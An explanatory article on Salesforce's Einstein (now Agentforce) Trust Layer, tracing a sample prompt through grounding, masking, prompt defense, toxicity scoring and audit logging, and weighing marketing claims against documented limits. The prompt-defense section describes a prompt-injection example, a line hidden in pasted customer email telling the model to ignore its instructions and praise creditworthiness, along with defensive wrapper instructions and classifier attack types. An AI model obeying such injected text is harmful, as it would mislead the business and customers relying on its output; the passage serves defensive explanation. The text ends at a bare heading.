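# The Einstein Trust Layer: Salesforce's safeguards for generative AI in business software

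## What is the Einstein Trust Layer, and how has Salesforce sold it?

The Einstein Trust Layer is a set of safeguards in the software of Salesforce, a San Francisco company whose main product is customer relationship management (CRM) software. It stands between the records that businesses keep in Salesforce and large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that produce text in response to text. Salesforce uses these models, many of them made by outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to draft emails, summarize support cases and answer customers' questions. Salesforce announced the layer in June 2023 and has since extended it to agents, which are AI systems that plan steps and act through tools, for example by looking up an order or changing a record.

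Companies use CRM software to store what they know about their customers. A typical record holds a customer's name, email address, phone number, purchases and complaints, along with notes from sales calls and the size of the deal a salesperson hopes to close. Permissions in the software limit what each employee can see. At a bank, for example, they may prevent one banker from seeing another banker's client records.

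A language model doesn't come with a company's customer records. To write something useful about a customer, it needs the customer's details in its prompt, which is the full text sent to the model, including instructions and any company data. Suppose a support employee wants a reply to someone whose delivery is late. The employee clicks a button, and the software assembles a prompt with the customer's name, order and case history. Without these details, the model could write only a form letter. But if an outside company runs the model, part of the customer's file leaves Salesforce's infrastructure when the prompt is sent.

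In early 2023, few buyers could say what happened to their data after it was sent to a generative AI model. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Samsung, Amazon and Apple were among the companies that ordered staff not to use ChatGPT, as the analyst Thomas Wieberneit recalled in aheadCRM's *Salesforce lets the Genie out of the bottle!*. Wieberneit also noted that European data protection law lets people demand the deletion of their data, but a model that has learned from a customer's record holds it spread across its parameters, with no separate file to delete. According to IDC's *Salesforce Einstein GPT Trust Layer*, technology buyers were asking the research firm about governance and risk more often than about anything else.

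The Trust Layer is a single checkpoint between Salesforce's applications and the model, through which both requests and answers pass. It has five main parts. Grounding adds relevant company data to the prompt, limited to what the user may see, so that the answer is based on the company's own records. Data masking replaces personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and email addresses, with placeholders before the model receives the prompt, then restores the real values in the answer. Zero data retention is a contractual commitment by outside model providers not to train on prompts and answers or keep them after processing. Toxicity scoring uses a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the text is to be abusive or harmful. The audit trail stores the prompts, answers, scores and user feedback so that the company can review them later.

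### From Einstein GPT Trust Layer to Agentforce Trust Layer

Salesforce presented the layer on June 12, 2023, as part of AI Cloud, a bundle of generative AI features for sales, service, marketing and commerce (Salesforce, 2023). It was then called the Einstein GPT Trust Layer, after Einstein, Salesforce's brand for AI. The company wrote that the layer "sets a new industry standard for trusted enterprise AI". It offered an AI Cloud starter pack for $360,000 a year and promised to make the layer generally available within the month.

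When Salesforce announced general availability in July, it listed five available features: zero data retention, encryption of the traffic to and from the model, checks on which data a user may add to a prompt, a store for user feedback, and the audit trail. The list omitted masking and toxicity detection, which both Wieberneit and Opus Research, a firm that follows customer-service technology, had included among the layer's services in June. Both features appeared in September, when Salesforce (2023) introduced Einstein Copilot, a chat assistant for its applications, and promised unspecified "enhancements" to the layer for October. So during its first months on sale, the layer apparently lacked two of the five parts that now define it.

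By September, Salesforce had dropped "GPT" from the name. It later changed the name to "Einstein Trust Layer" in the summary at the top of the June announcement on its website, but left the old name in the body (Salesforce, 2023).

A year later, Salesforce (2024) launched Agentforce, its product for building and running agents on customers' data, and made Einstein Copilot part of it. The price started at $2 per conversation. Agentforce included the Trust Layer. No Jitter reported that Clara Shih, the head of Salesforce's AI division, listed the "existing Einstein Trust Layer" among the guardrails for agents, and the launch text in BigDATAwire described it as built-in trust and security.

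Salesforce has since begun renaming the layer to match the product. Its training unit *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* uses the new name in the title but "Einstein Trust Layer" in the text, as does Salesforce's *Large Language Model Data Masking in the Agentforce Trust Layer*. Both names refer to the same safeguards. Not all of them cover agents, however. Salesforce says in the first unit that masking is currently off for agents. Press accounts sometimes miss this. In *Salesforce*, a report on agent security for the German technology site heise, Härtfelder described the layer as removing personal data before an outside model receives it.

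### Trust as the reason to buy

Salesforce began its sales pitch in the June 2023 announcement by describing a "trust gap": business leaders wanted generative AI but were wary of it. As evidence, Salesforce cited its own survey, in which 73% of employees believed that generative AI brings new security risks, and nearly 60% of those who planned to use it did not know how to keep data secure. These figures measure worry, not how often data had leaked or whether Salesforce's remedy worked. Salesforce gave even less support for its claim to a new industry standard, citing no test, certificate or comparison with a rival.

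Salesforce also made its promise about customer data firmer as the product neared release to customers. In June it said the layer "will help prevent" models from retaining sensitive customer data. In July it said the layer "prevents customer data from being stored outside Salesforce", and by September it said a customer's data "will never be retained" by outside providers. Salesforce gave no reason for the firmer wording, and by Wieberneit's account the mechanism, an agreement with each provider, already existed in June. Salesforce made its boldest claim about accuracy in the first announcement, which said that prompts rich in company data would give teams value "without hallucinations", meaning without invented facts. In TechTarget's *Salesforce moves forward with secure, private generative AI*, Salesforce executive Patrick Stokes claimed only a reduction in hallucinations.

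Marc Benioff, Salesforce's co-founder and chief executive, presented the companies behind large language models as a threat to corporate data. "These LLMs are hungry for our data," he told the audience at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, in September 2023. He said these companies had mostly stolen their training data and wanted corporate data next. CRN's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2023* (2023) printed the keynote at length, including the line that Salesforce has used ever since to set itself apart: "Your data isn't our product." TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO* (2023) quoted another line, "The AI revolution is a trust revolution". The Australian trade outlet Mi3 interpreted this message as a bid for moral high ground over the likes of Google and Meta. The product announcements repeated the message, and ITPro's *Dreamforce 2023* (2023) noted how often Salesforce mentioned the Trust Layer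 when promoting Einstein Copilot.

Benioff did not say which LLM companies he meant, but his accusation seemed to cover Salesforce's own suppliers. Salesforce's June announcement had listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere among the sources of models for AI Cloud. The accusation still fit its sales pitch, because Salesforce was offering to stand between its customers and the companies it was warning them about, and the warning made that role more valuable.

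Benioff made a better argument in the same speech. He described a bank's chief executive who planned to put all the bank's customer information into an LLM and had not considered that one banker is not allowed to see another's clients. A model trained on every record cannot reliably limit each user to the records they are allowed to see, but a system that retrieves records when a user makes a request can apply that user's permissions first. This is a reason to ground prompts inside the CRM software, whatever the model companies' motives.

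Analysts in 2023 mostly agreed that the layer met a real demand. IDC called the launch "an important step", and Wieberneit thought Salesforce had done an exemplary job. Don Fluckinger, an analyst at TechTarget's research arm, said that vendors used to promote AI for its efficiency and now put trust first. He thought this was "probably a smart move" given the headlines, but his comment was about the marketing and did not assess the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2023) was more cautious on launch day, writing that the layer "is said to" keep proprietary data out of public models.

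Opus Research gave Salesforce credit but added that such safeguards "should be table stakes" for every vendor, which is hard to reconcile with calling the layer a new industry standard. Pombriant (2023), in *Trusted Gen AI Is Wide of the Mark*, objected to the word "trusted", which seemed to be "priming us to think a certain way"; a follow-up column was titled *Salesforce's Trusted AI Layer Makes Sense After All*. Mitchell (2023), in *Salesforce Announces AI Cloud*, complained of the "lofty price tag" and found many of the AI products around the layer half-baked. Wieberneit also thought the price was out of reach for most small and mid-sized businesses, and pointed out that Salesforce alone cannot guarantee what an outside provider does with a prompt. After Dreamforce, aheadCRM (2023) asked what data Salesforce had used to train the industry-specific models it was selling if, as its slogan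 said, customers' data is not the product. The blog expected an easy answer but had not yet seen one.

### The contrast with Microsoft

In 2024 Benioff used the same theme against Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, which he began attacking on an earnings call in August. On October 17 he wrote on X that Copilot "just doesn't work" and that the research firm Gartner had found it "spilling data everywhere", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff blasts rival Microsoft's 'disappointing' Copilot*. He also called it "Clippy 2.0", after Microsoft's retired paper-clip assistant. Four days later he blamed Copilot's problems on Microsoft's lack of "the data, metadata, and enterprise security models", according to a post in Windows Central, and said that Agentforce had data, models, workflows and security in one platform.

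The one Gartner figure that Benioff cited in an interview was about adoption, not leaks. It showed that 6% of 132 IT leaders had finished a Copilot pilot and were moving to wide use. Jared Spataro, a Microsoft vice president, had told Fortune (2024) in August that the company was "hearing something quite different" from customers, whose number had grown 60% in a quarter. Neither figure measures which product protects data better.

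Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir agreed with part of the criticism, saying that Copilots did not work very well and that few customers were deploying them. But she also attributed Benioff's tone to the "aggressive marketing claims" typical of Dreamforce. Fluckinger added in TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot AI battle heats up* that Microsoft Copilot is for general office work, while Agentforce is for sales, service and marketing. Salesforce had also been selling a product called Einstein Copilot until it changed the name that year.

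### The same words on other products

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, also sells an "AI Trust Layer", and its masking works in much the same way. UiPath's *PII masking* gives the example of a request to call John Doe, which reaches the model as a request to call person_1. The software then restores the name in the reply. Customers must switch masking on themselves, but they can do so for agents, where Salesforce currently has it off. If a customer switches it on without the right license, the agent fails, so that nobody mistakes unmasked data for masked data. This suggests that "table stakes" was the better description of the layer's place in the market.

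Salesforce meanwhile applied the word "trusted" to more and more of its platform. In October 2025 it unveiled a "Trusted AI Foundation", in which trust meant accuracy, context and control at least as much as secrecy. In August 2026 Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, a partnership that lets salespeople work on Salesforce data from inside Anthropic's assistant Claude. Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026) identified zero data retention as the partnership's big theme. Salesforce was thus still using its July 2023 promise to sell software three years later, now in partnership with one of the LLM companies.

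On September 10, 2026, Salesforce announced the Trusted Enterprise AI Harness. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with data, tools and limits. Salesforce's has six capabilities, which it illustrates with the question "Can we fulfill this order today?" Trusted Context finds the contract and the stock, Trusted Agency works out what has to happen, and Trusted Action reserves the goods. Trusted Governance applies company policy, Trusted Security restricts what the agent may see and do, and Trusted Models picks the model. Above these, an AI Control Plane gives a company one place to register its agents, including those from other vendors, monitor them and control their cost.

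Many of the underlying technologies are already on sale, but the new capabilities and the unified product are not. Salesforce plans to begin the rollout in "early fiscal FY28", which Keenan (2026), in *Rohan Kumar's Enterprise Harness Just Became a Product*, calculated to be February 2027 at the earliest. Keenan, whose firm Salesforce pays for advice, also reported that two of the six capabilities did not exist yet. That claim rests on a slightly weaker statement by Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's head of engineering, that there were "things we need to go build", especially in "trusted security and the FinOps piece". FinOps, the control of what agents cost, is not one of the six, and Salesforce lists cost control under the Control Plane. The security gap is more significant because Salesforce sells trust. Salesforce partly addressed it on December 3 by announcing Agent Identity, which gives each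 agent its own scope of access. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, gives the example of an agent that may read account details and draft an email but may not send it.

Salesforce did not mention the Einstein Trust Layer in the harness announcement. Keenan presumes that Trusted Security and Trusted Models have absorbed it. The descriptions fit, since Trusted Security covers data protection and Trusted Models covers the choice of model. Grounding looks like the origin of Trusted Context. But Salesforce still teaches the layer as a separate product, and its 2026 training courses on agents include a module called *The Agentforce Trust Layer*.

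## What happens to a prompt on its way to the model and back?

Salesforce explains the Trust Layer by following one prompt through it. In the 2023 version for developers, an employee wants an account overview for a customer named William Clark. Salesforce has since changed the toxicity detector and added a masking method, but the stages still run in the same order.

The prompt starts as a template, a reusable text with gaps for data. Salesforce's applications come with ready-made templates, and companies can write their own in a tool called Prompt Builder. The first line of this one would look like this:

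> Write an account overview for the customer {{{Contact.Name}}}.

The expression in braces is a merge field, which refers to a field in the customer's record. Other merge fields stand for Clark's description, lifetime spend and year of first purchase. Two more references retrieve open tasks and recent orders.

### Filling in the data

The software first replaces the merge fields with values from the contact record, a stage Salesforce calls secure data retrieval. It takes the values from the page if the employee has Clark's record open, or queries the database if an automated process made the request.

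In both cases the user's own permissions apply, down to single fields, as Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a training unit, explains. An employee who may not see lifetime spend should therefore get an overview without it. Salesforce adds in the same unit that the retrieved data "doesn't contain any private information". That cannot be right, because the sample prompt just below it contains a client's name and street address. Permissions limit who can put a detail into a prompt, but the detail is as private as before. After this stage the line reads:

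> Write an account overview for the customer William Clark.

Next comes dynamic grounding, which adds data from outside the contact record. Flow, Salesforce's tool for automated workflows, fetches the tasks that mention Clark. Data Cloud, a store that combines data from many systems and has gone by the name Data 360 since October 2025, supplies the recent orders. A flow can also call an outside system. For questions that a customer's record can't answer, semantic search looks for passages with a related meaning, such as a paragraph about minimum credit scores in a help article. With invented details for Clark, the prompt might now read:

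> Write an account overview for the customer William Clark. Lifetime spend: $4,200. First purchase: 2019. Open task: call about late delivery. Latest order: two office chairs.

### Masking the name

If the company has turned on masking and the request doesn't come from an agent, the layer next searches the prompt for sensitive values. It can find them in three ways.

Pattern matching works for values with a fixed form, such as social security numbers. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (Shrivastava and Gupta, 2025), which draws on Salesforce's documentation, describes combining regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, with context words near the value. Names of people and companies have no fixed form, so Salesforce trains machine learning models to recognize them.

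Field classification relies on the company's own labels. If an administrator has marked a field as sensitive, the layer can mask its value whatever the value looks like. Salesforce presented this method in *See What's New with Einstein, Slack, and Platform Spring '25*. According to RDA Digital, a Salesforce partner, the relevant labels include encryption with the Shield add-on, a compliance category such as PII or HIPAA (the US health privacy law), and a sensitivity level such as "confidential".

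In the example, the name detector finds "William Clark". The layer replaces the name with its type and a number, starting from zero, so that a second person in the same prompt would become PERSON_1:

> Write an account overview for the customer PERSON_0. Lifetime spend: $4,200. First purchase: 2019. Open task: call about late delivery. Latest order: two office chairs.

The layer temporarily stores the link between the placeholder PERSON_0 and the name William Clark so that it can restore the name in the answer. The model can still write a sensible overview because the placeholder is labeled as a person.

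Everything else in the prompt goes to the model unchanged. In Salesforce's hands-on exercise *Configure LLM Data Masking Policies*, the types masked by default are names, email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and US social security numbers. These don't include Clark's spending and orders, or company names, although an administrator can add company names.

Salesforce has described the masked values in two incompatible ways. In its article *LLM Data Masking*, Salesforce says the layer replaces personal data with "fictional but realistic approximations", which suggests that William Clark might become Peter Jones, for example. But in its developer documentation, Salesforce specifies "placeholder text based on what it represents", and its training units show labels such as PERSON_0 and NAME_1. The training exercise also lets users open a window that lists each placeholder beside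 the real value. The documentation thus supports placeholders. The difference matters if the layer fails to restore the real values, because an employee will notice PERSON_0 in a finished email but might well send one addressed to Peter Jones.

Masking can also remove too much. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* gives the example of a user who asks for help downloading an Amazon app. If the layer masks Amazon as a company name, the model can't identify the app. In another example, a ten-digit order number looks like a US phone number, so the layer masks the number of the order the model is supposed to summarize.

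The layer can also make the opposite error and leave sensitive data unmasked, because it masks a credit card number only if the number is valid. In the exercise, users replace a valid number with an invalid one and see it go through unmasked. A customer who mistypes one digit of a card number in a chat could therefore send all the other digits to the model.

A developer who calls a model directly should specify the language and country of the text, because the layer otherwise assumes US English. Salesforce's *Specify Languages and Locales with Models API* warns that wrong settings limit both masking and toxicity scoring. When masking is on, a prompt can have at most 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), even if the model accepts more, so a company with very long prompts may have to choose between masking and the model's full capacity.

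### Adding instructions against manipulation

After masking, the layer adds instructions to the start and end of the prompt. Salesforce calls this prompt defense. With the instructions paraphrased in brackets, Clark's prompt becomes:

> [Treat what follows with caution.] Write an account overview for the customer PERSON_0. Lifetime spend: $4,200. First purchase: 2019. Open task: call about late delivery. Latest order: two office chairs. [Do not give answers for which you have no data.]

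The second instruction is meant to keep the model from inventing facts about Clark. The first defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that the model reads. The open task in this prompt is an obvious place to hide them. If an employee pasted into it an email from Clark that contained a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and praise Clark's creditworthiness, that line would become part of the prompt.

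Salesforce's *Mitigating LLM Risks* describes two techniques. "Instruction defense" adds an instruction to be careful with the text that follows, and "prompt enclosure" separates the user's text from the rest of the prompt. Salesforce concedes in the paper that there is "no certain method to prevent such attacks" inside the model. The layer's instructions and the attacker's reach the model as parts of one text, and the model may follow either.

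Prompt defense is also available in fewer places than the rest of the layer. Salesforce offers it in Prompt Builder and in two interfaces through which other software can run prompt templates. Developers can also send their own prompts through the Models API, an interface to the language models themselves. Salesforce says that all calls to the Models API go through the Trust Layer, but doesn't list it among the places where prompt defense is available, so developers who use it probably can't count on the added instructions.

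Salesforce has also trained classifiers to recognize injection attempts. *SFR-Guard*, a Salesforce article about its family of safety models, lists six kinds of attack, including role-play with malicious intent, attempts to extract the hidden parts of a prompt, and strings of seemingly random characters that get around a model's safeguards. Such a classifier examines the text from outside the model and doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. Salesforce says that some models in the family run in the Trust Layer, but doesn't say which.

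### Through the gateway

The LLM gateway sends the finished prompt to the model the application specifies. It gives applications a common interface, so a company can switch models without rebuilding its software. OpenAI was the first outside partner, in 2023, and the Models API now also offers models from Anthropic and Google.

Where the prompt goes depends on the model. Salesforce's own models run inside its trust boundary, the infrastructure under its control. Models from partners such as OpenAI run in what Salesforce calls a shared trust boundary. Customers can also connect models that run on their own infrastructure.

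The gateway encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard that also protects web traffic, so outsiders cannot read it in transit. The provider can still read it, because its model needs the text in readable form. The earlier masking and the provider's contract with Salesforce protect Clark's name from the provider.

### Scoring the answer

The model returns an answer that still contains the placeholder:

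> PERSON_0 has been a customer since 2019 and has spent $4,200. A call about a late delivery is still open.

Before restoring the name, the layer runs the answer through a toxicity detector. Salesforce's current categories are hate (hatred of a group, or threats against it), identity (attacks on a person's identity), violence, physical harm (including dangerous advice and self-harm), sexual content and profanity. Companies that compare old records with new ones have to allow for changes in this list. In 2023 it also included a general toxicity category, and *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) lists eight categories, including one for biased text.

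Each category gets its own score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be toxic. Salesforce has also described an overall safety score that combines the categories and runs in the opposite direction, from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). Clark's overview should score close to 0 for violence and close to 1 for overall safety. Someone who confused the two scales could set up a filter that catches harmless answers instead of dangerous ones.

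Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, another training unit, contradicts the 2023 walkthrough by describing an overall toxicity score on which 1 is the *most* toxic. The two may refer to different numbers, or one of them may be wrong. The category scores are safer to build on because Salesforce's descriptions agree on whether a higher score means more toxic.

Along with the scores, the layer returns a flag called isDetected. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, "true" means high confidence that the text contains toxic language, while "false" means only that the detector found none, so the text may still be toxic. For example, if the detector didn't recognize a regional insult in Clark's overview, the flag would be "false".

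According to the same documentation, developers and customers decide what happens when the flag is "true". The layer passes the answer, the flag and the scores to the application, which may block the text, show a warning or do nothing. Other accounts describe a stricter layer. In Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, a unit on marketing agents, the layer itself blocks hateful or abusive replies, and Härtfelder wrote that the layer restores the real data only after an answer has passed the checks. Particular products may well work this way. But the developer documentation is more exact and describes scores and a flag, with no automatic block, so a company that builds its own application has to write the rule that stops a toxic answer.

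The detector has changed several times. In 2023 it scored only English, using a rule-based profanity filter and a version of Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, that Salesforce had trained on 2.3 million prompts. Salesforce later described a detector that combined the profanity filter with DistilBERT, a compact model for classifying text, and covered six languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. By then it could score incoming prompts as well as answers, which helps when the abuse comes from a customer.

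The newest SFR-Guard models build on Phi-3-mini, a small generative model from Microsoft, and one of them checks for both toxicity and prompt injection. Models like BERT usually accept only 512 or 1,024 tokens at once, so Salesforce had to split a long answer into pieces and combine the scores. Phi-3-mini accepts 128,000 tokens, enough to judge a long document whole, including an insult that makes sense only in light of an earlier page. Salesforce hasn't made clear whether the new models have replaced DistilBERT in the Trust Layer.

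### Restoring the name and recording the exchange

The layer now looks up PERSON_0 in the stored mapping and puts the name back:

> William Clark has been a customer since 2019 and has spent $4,200. A call about a late delivery is still open.

The employee can accept, edit or reject the text, and Salesforce records the choice as implicit feedback. The employee can also give explicit feedback with a thumbs up or thumbs down and a reason. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that a person check most answers before they reach a customer.

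The exchange then goes into the audit trail, which sits in the company's own Data 360 account. (How long it stays there is a matter for the next section.) Salesforce publishes the exact structure of these records: Salesforce's *Gen Ai Gateway Request DMO* covers the request, Salesforce's *Gen Ai Response Generation DMO* the answer, and Salesforce's *Gen Ai Content Quality DMO* the toxicity results. DMO stands for data model object, in effect a table in Data 360. For Clark's overview, the entry would contain the following:

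| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The prompt with "William Clark" and the masked prompt with "PERSON_0"; the template, model and provider; the user and the time; whether masking and toxicity scoring were on |
| Answer | The text with the placeholder and the text with the real name |
| Toxicity | The flag and the category scores |
| Feedback | Whether the employee accepted, edited or rejected the text; any rating and comment |

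Some applications change an answer before showing it, for example by translating it. Bhonsle explains that the audit trail then stores both the original and the changed version, because the employee's feedback refers to the changed one.

An auditor can use the two versions of the prompt to check what the provider received. But the audit trail also keeps Clark's name in readable form, so people with access to it can see personal data that was masked from the model. A company therefore has to restrict access to the trail as carefully as access to its customer records.

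### When the detector misses a name

Suppose that the detector fails to recognize "William Clark" as a name. Bhonsle writes that the removal of personal data comes with a "probability of error", so this will sometimes happen. The layer finds nothing to replace and creates no mapping. It adds the defense instructions, which have no bearing on privacy, and the gateway encrypts the prompt and sends it. The provider decrypts it and runs the model on this line:

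> Write an account overview for the customer William Clark.

The provider now has the name, along with Clark's spending and orders, and his only remaining protection is the provider's contractual promise to delete the prompt.

The model includes the real name in its overview. The toxicity detector doesn't flag it, since a name isn't toxic, and the demasking stage has no placeholder to replace. The employee sees the same text as if masking had worked. The audit entry would also show masking as switched on, because that field apparently records the setting and not the result. To discover the leak, someone would have to open the masked version of the prompt and notice the name in it.

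A company can check for such failures before it uses a template. The Resolved Prompt preview tab in Prompt Builder shows the text that goes to the model. If Clark's name appears there, an administrator can classify the name field as sensitive, and the layer should then mask its value without relying on the name detector. This works for the merge field at the start of the prompt, but not for a name in the notes of an open task, where an employee may have typed "call Bill Clark's wife, Joy, about the chairs". For free text like this, the layer still depends on the detector to identify Joy as a person.

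## What does Salesforce promise, and where does each promise stop?

The provider's promise to delete William Clark's prompt is part of a contract with Salesforce. The other parts of the Trust Layer rest on different foundations. Grounding follows access rules, which give the same result every time if an administrator has set them correctly. Masking and toxicity scoring rely on statistical detectors, which will sometimes be wrong however well a company configures them. The parts also address different threats:

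| Safeguard | Rests on | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Contracts with model providers | A provider keeping prompts or training on them | The provider still reads the prompt, and customers can't check deletion |
| Grounding | Access rules | Users getting records they may not see | Permissions that are too broad; false statements by the model |
| Masking | Detectors and field labels | Personal details reaching an outside provider | Values the detector misses; everything agents send |
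| Toxicity scoring | A detector | Abusive text reaching employees or customers | Missed abuse; the application decides whether to block |
| Audit trail | Stored records | Errors and misuse going unnoticed | Helps only afterwards, and holds real names |

### The contract with the model provider

OpenAI lets other companies' software use its models through an interface called an API. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it normally removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days. It keeps them that long partly to look for abuse. Salesforce obtained an exception. According to Salesforce's training, OpenAI stores nothing from Salesforce's customers, and Salesforce checks for abuse itself. OpenAI therefore can't go back through stored prompts to find an attack that Salesforce's detectors missed.

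Salesforce writes in the same unit that the model "forgets the prompt" once it has answered. This wording is confusing because a model doesn't learn from a prompt just by answering it. The danger is a copy in the provider's logs, which an intruder could steal or the provider could later use for training.

The company that must discard the prompt is sometimes a cloud provider rather than the model's maker. According to Salesforce's privacy FAQ (2025), OpenAI receives some prompts directly, while others go to Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Prompts for Anthropic's models go to Amazon. Salesforce says it has a data processing agreement with whichever company receives the data, but customers have to ask their account executive which models their own agents use.

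The zero-retention promise doesn't cover where the data goes, either. Salesforce (2025) lists the United States as the only location for its subcontractor OpenAI, while Microsoft's locations include Germany, France and Japan. When OpenAI's service fails, Salesforce temporarily sends the prompts to Microsoft, in the customer's own region if there is capacity.

Salesforce's data retention promise doesn't cover models that customers connect themselves, which fall under the customer's own contract with the provider. If a bank connected its ordinary OpenAI account, OpenAI's 30-day retention period would apply, even though the bank's employees were working inside Salesforce.

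Customers can't check any of this from inside the product, because the audit trail shows what Salesforce sent and what came back, but not what happened on the provider's servers afterwards. In *Einstein Platform Security, Privacy and Architecture* (2026), part of its contract documentation, Salesforce says that regular audits cover its subcontractors' compliance. It also promises to notify customers "without undue delay" once it becomes aware of an unauthorized disclosure. In both cases the customer relies on Salesforce to find the problem.

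A lawsuit tested zero retention in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models, and in May a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Days later, the court refused to narrow the order, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI therefore kept data from most ChatGPT users and ordinary API customers for months instead of deleting it within 30 days. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero retention agreements because it had never stored their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but in October it still held some data from April to September.

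This is the best evidence that the arrangement protects Salesforce's customers, and it shows why never storing data is safer than promising to delete it later. But it is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't mention Salesforce. The conclusion therefore also depends on Salesforce having sent its traffic through the zero retention service, as it says it does.

Zero retention applies to the providers and doesn't limit what Salesforce itself may do with customer data. In the FAQ, Salesforce says it doesn't currently train generative models on customer data and would need customers to opt in before it did. The opt-in requirement is in the product terms, and under Salesforce's *Product Terms Directory*, the terms in force when an order starts apply until the order ends. However, Salesforce states in the 2026 documentation that by using the services, customers consent to the use of their data "in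 anonymized and aggregated form" for purposes that include research, marketing and benchmarking. Benioff's line "Your data isn't our product" is therefore more accurate for individual records than for the statistics Salesforce draws from them.

### What stays in the audit trail

The audit trail keeps the text that the provider must discard, including Clark's real name. Each company decides how long to keep its copy. According to *Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer*, a guide by the competing vendor eesel AI, Salesforce also holds the data for 30 days for compliance. *Einstein Trust Layer*, by Flosum, which sells release tools for Salesforce, repeats a warning from Salesforce's help pages that agents may leave data in storage even when the provider retains nothing.

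So if Clark asks the company to erase his data, someone has to delete his contact record and also search for him in old prompts and answers. A short retention period makes that search easier but leaves less evidence when something goes wrong. Atlan's *Agentforce Data Governance* points out that the EU's AI Act will also require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

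The audit trail exists only if an administrator turns on data collection, and Salesforce says administrators can turn it off again at any time. Reports then show a gap, so an auditor can see that records are missing but not what happened during that period.

When a customer cancels, Salesforce may keep data from its Einstein services in inactive status for up to 120 days. It then has up to 120 more days to delete or overwrite the data.

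### Whose permissions an agent uses

Access rules protect Clark's record from employees who have no reason to see it. What an agent can see depends on whose permissions it uses. Atlan, which sells data governance software, cites Salesforce's help pages to explain that a service agent talking to someone who hasn't logged in runs under its own account, the EinsteinServiceAgent User, and can read whatever that account can read. The agent uses the person's own permissions only if they have logged in to a customer site built on Salesforce.

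Suppose an administrator lets the agent's account read all orders, so that the agent can answer anyone who asks about a delivery. The access rules then no longer stop the agent from telling a stranger about Clark's order. The administrator can instruct the agent to check who is asking, but the model may not follow the instruction.

### Masking switched off for agents

Salesforce switched masking off for Agentforce, apparently in 2024. In an article on the decision, Salesforce says that masking slowed agents down and interfered with their planning and actions, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. It gives the example of an agent that has to look up an account and list similar ones, but has nothing to compare them with because the layer has masked the first account's details. Salesforce gives no figures for the delay or the loss of accuracy, so outsiders can't judge how large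 the problem was.

Masking remains available for features such as Service Replies, which drafts answers for support staff, and for prompt templates that employees run. Atlan reports, citing the help pages, that masking is off when an agent calls a template. The same overview would therefore reach the model with the placeholder PERSON_0 if an employee requested it, but with the name "William Clark" if an agent did.

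In place of masking, Salesforce points to its zero retention agreements, access controls and guardrails, and Claude models that run inside the trust boundary. A retention agreement limits what the provider keeps, but the provider still receives the unmasked data. Access controls can keep Clark's address out of a prompt, but if the agent needs the address, the provider gets it. In its training on masking, Salesforce tells customers that even with zero retention "you may still want to make sure sensitive data is not exposed".

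The hosted Claude models come closest to replacing masking. They run on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and Salesforce says the traffic stays within its own private network there. The prompt goes to Amazon, which Salesforce names as the subcontractor in this case, and never reaches Anthropic. "Inside the trust boundary" here therefore means under Salesforce's control but on Amazon's machines. For many customers this adds little risk, because Amazon already hosts much of Salesforce's software and the records in it. But an agent that uses OpenAI's models still sends its data outside the boundary.

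ServiceNow, which sells software for handling IT and service requests, extends its masking to AI agents, and UiPath lets customers choose whether to mask data for theirs. Neither company shows that masked agents work as well as unmasked ones, but their customers, unlike Salesforce's, can accept a less accurate agent in exchange for more privacy.

### Claims that masking still protects agents

Masking was still off for agents in late 2026, according to Salesforce's training and guides from Atlan and Flosum. Buyers may well have read otherwise, in Härtfelder's report and elsewhere. In *Agentforce + Einstein Trust Layer*, a post on a Salesforce partner's blog, Kennedy (2025) wrote that models "never see" personal data and described an order-tracking agent whose prompts contained a masked name and order number.

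Salesforce has added to the confusion about masking in two documents. *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* names configurable masking among the safeguards between agents and models. The other document helps customers write data protection impact assessments, the risk reviews that European law requires for some uses of personal data, and it lists masking among the controls for Agentforce. The second error is more serious, because a company that copied the list into its assessment would record a safeguard that isn't running.

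Salesforce's *Business Associate Addendum Restrictions* sets conditions for handling patient data under HIPAA. The March 2026 version requires customers to use masking for Agentforce and Prompt Builder "to the extent within Customer's control". Customers can't control masking for agents because Salesforce has turned it off. On a literal reading, a hospital can meet the condition while its agents send patients' names to the model unmasked. Flosum advises customers to ask their account team how the rule applies.

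### Limits where masking still works

Even for the features that still use masking, Salesforce warns developers that "no model can guarantee 100% accuracy". It says its detectors were effective in internal tests but gives no error rate. It also says that data from several countries can make patterns harder to detect. For prompts above the 65,536-token limit, Salesforce refers developers to the instructions for turning masking off.

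Salesforce's 2026 documentation also forbids customers to submit card numbers, government ID numbers or bank account numbers to nearly all of these services, including Agentforce and Prompt Builder, even if masking could hide them. The default masking of card and social security numbers is therefore a safeguard against accidental submissions.

Those mistakes are easy to make, because a shop can't stop its customers from typing a card number into a chat. If an AI agent is answering, the number can reach the model as typed. Salesforce makes the shop responsible for complying with the law when the shop submits sensitive data.

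### Responsibility for the answer

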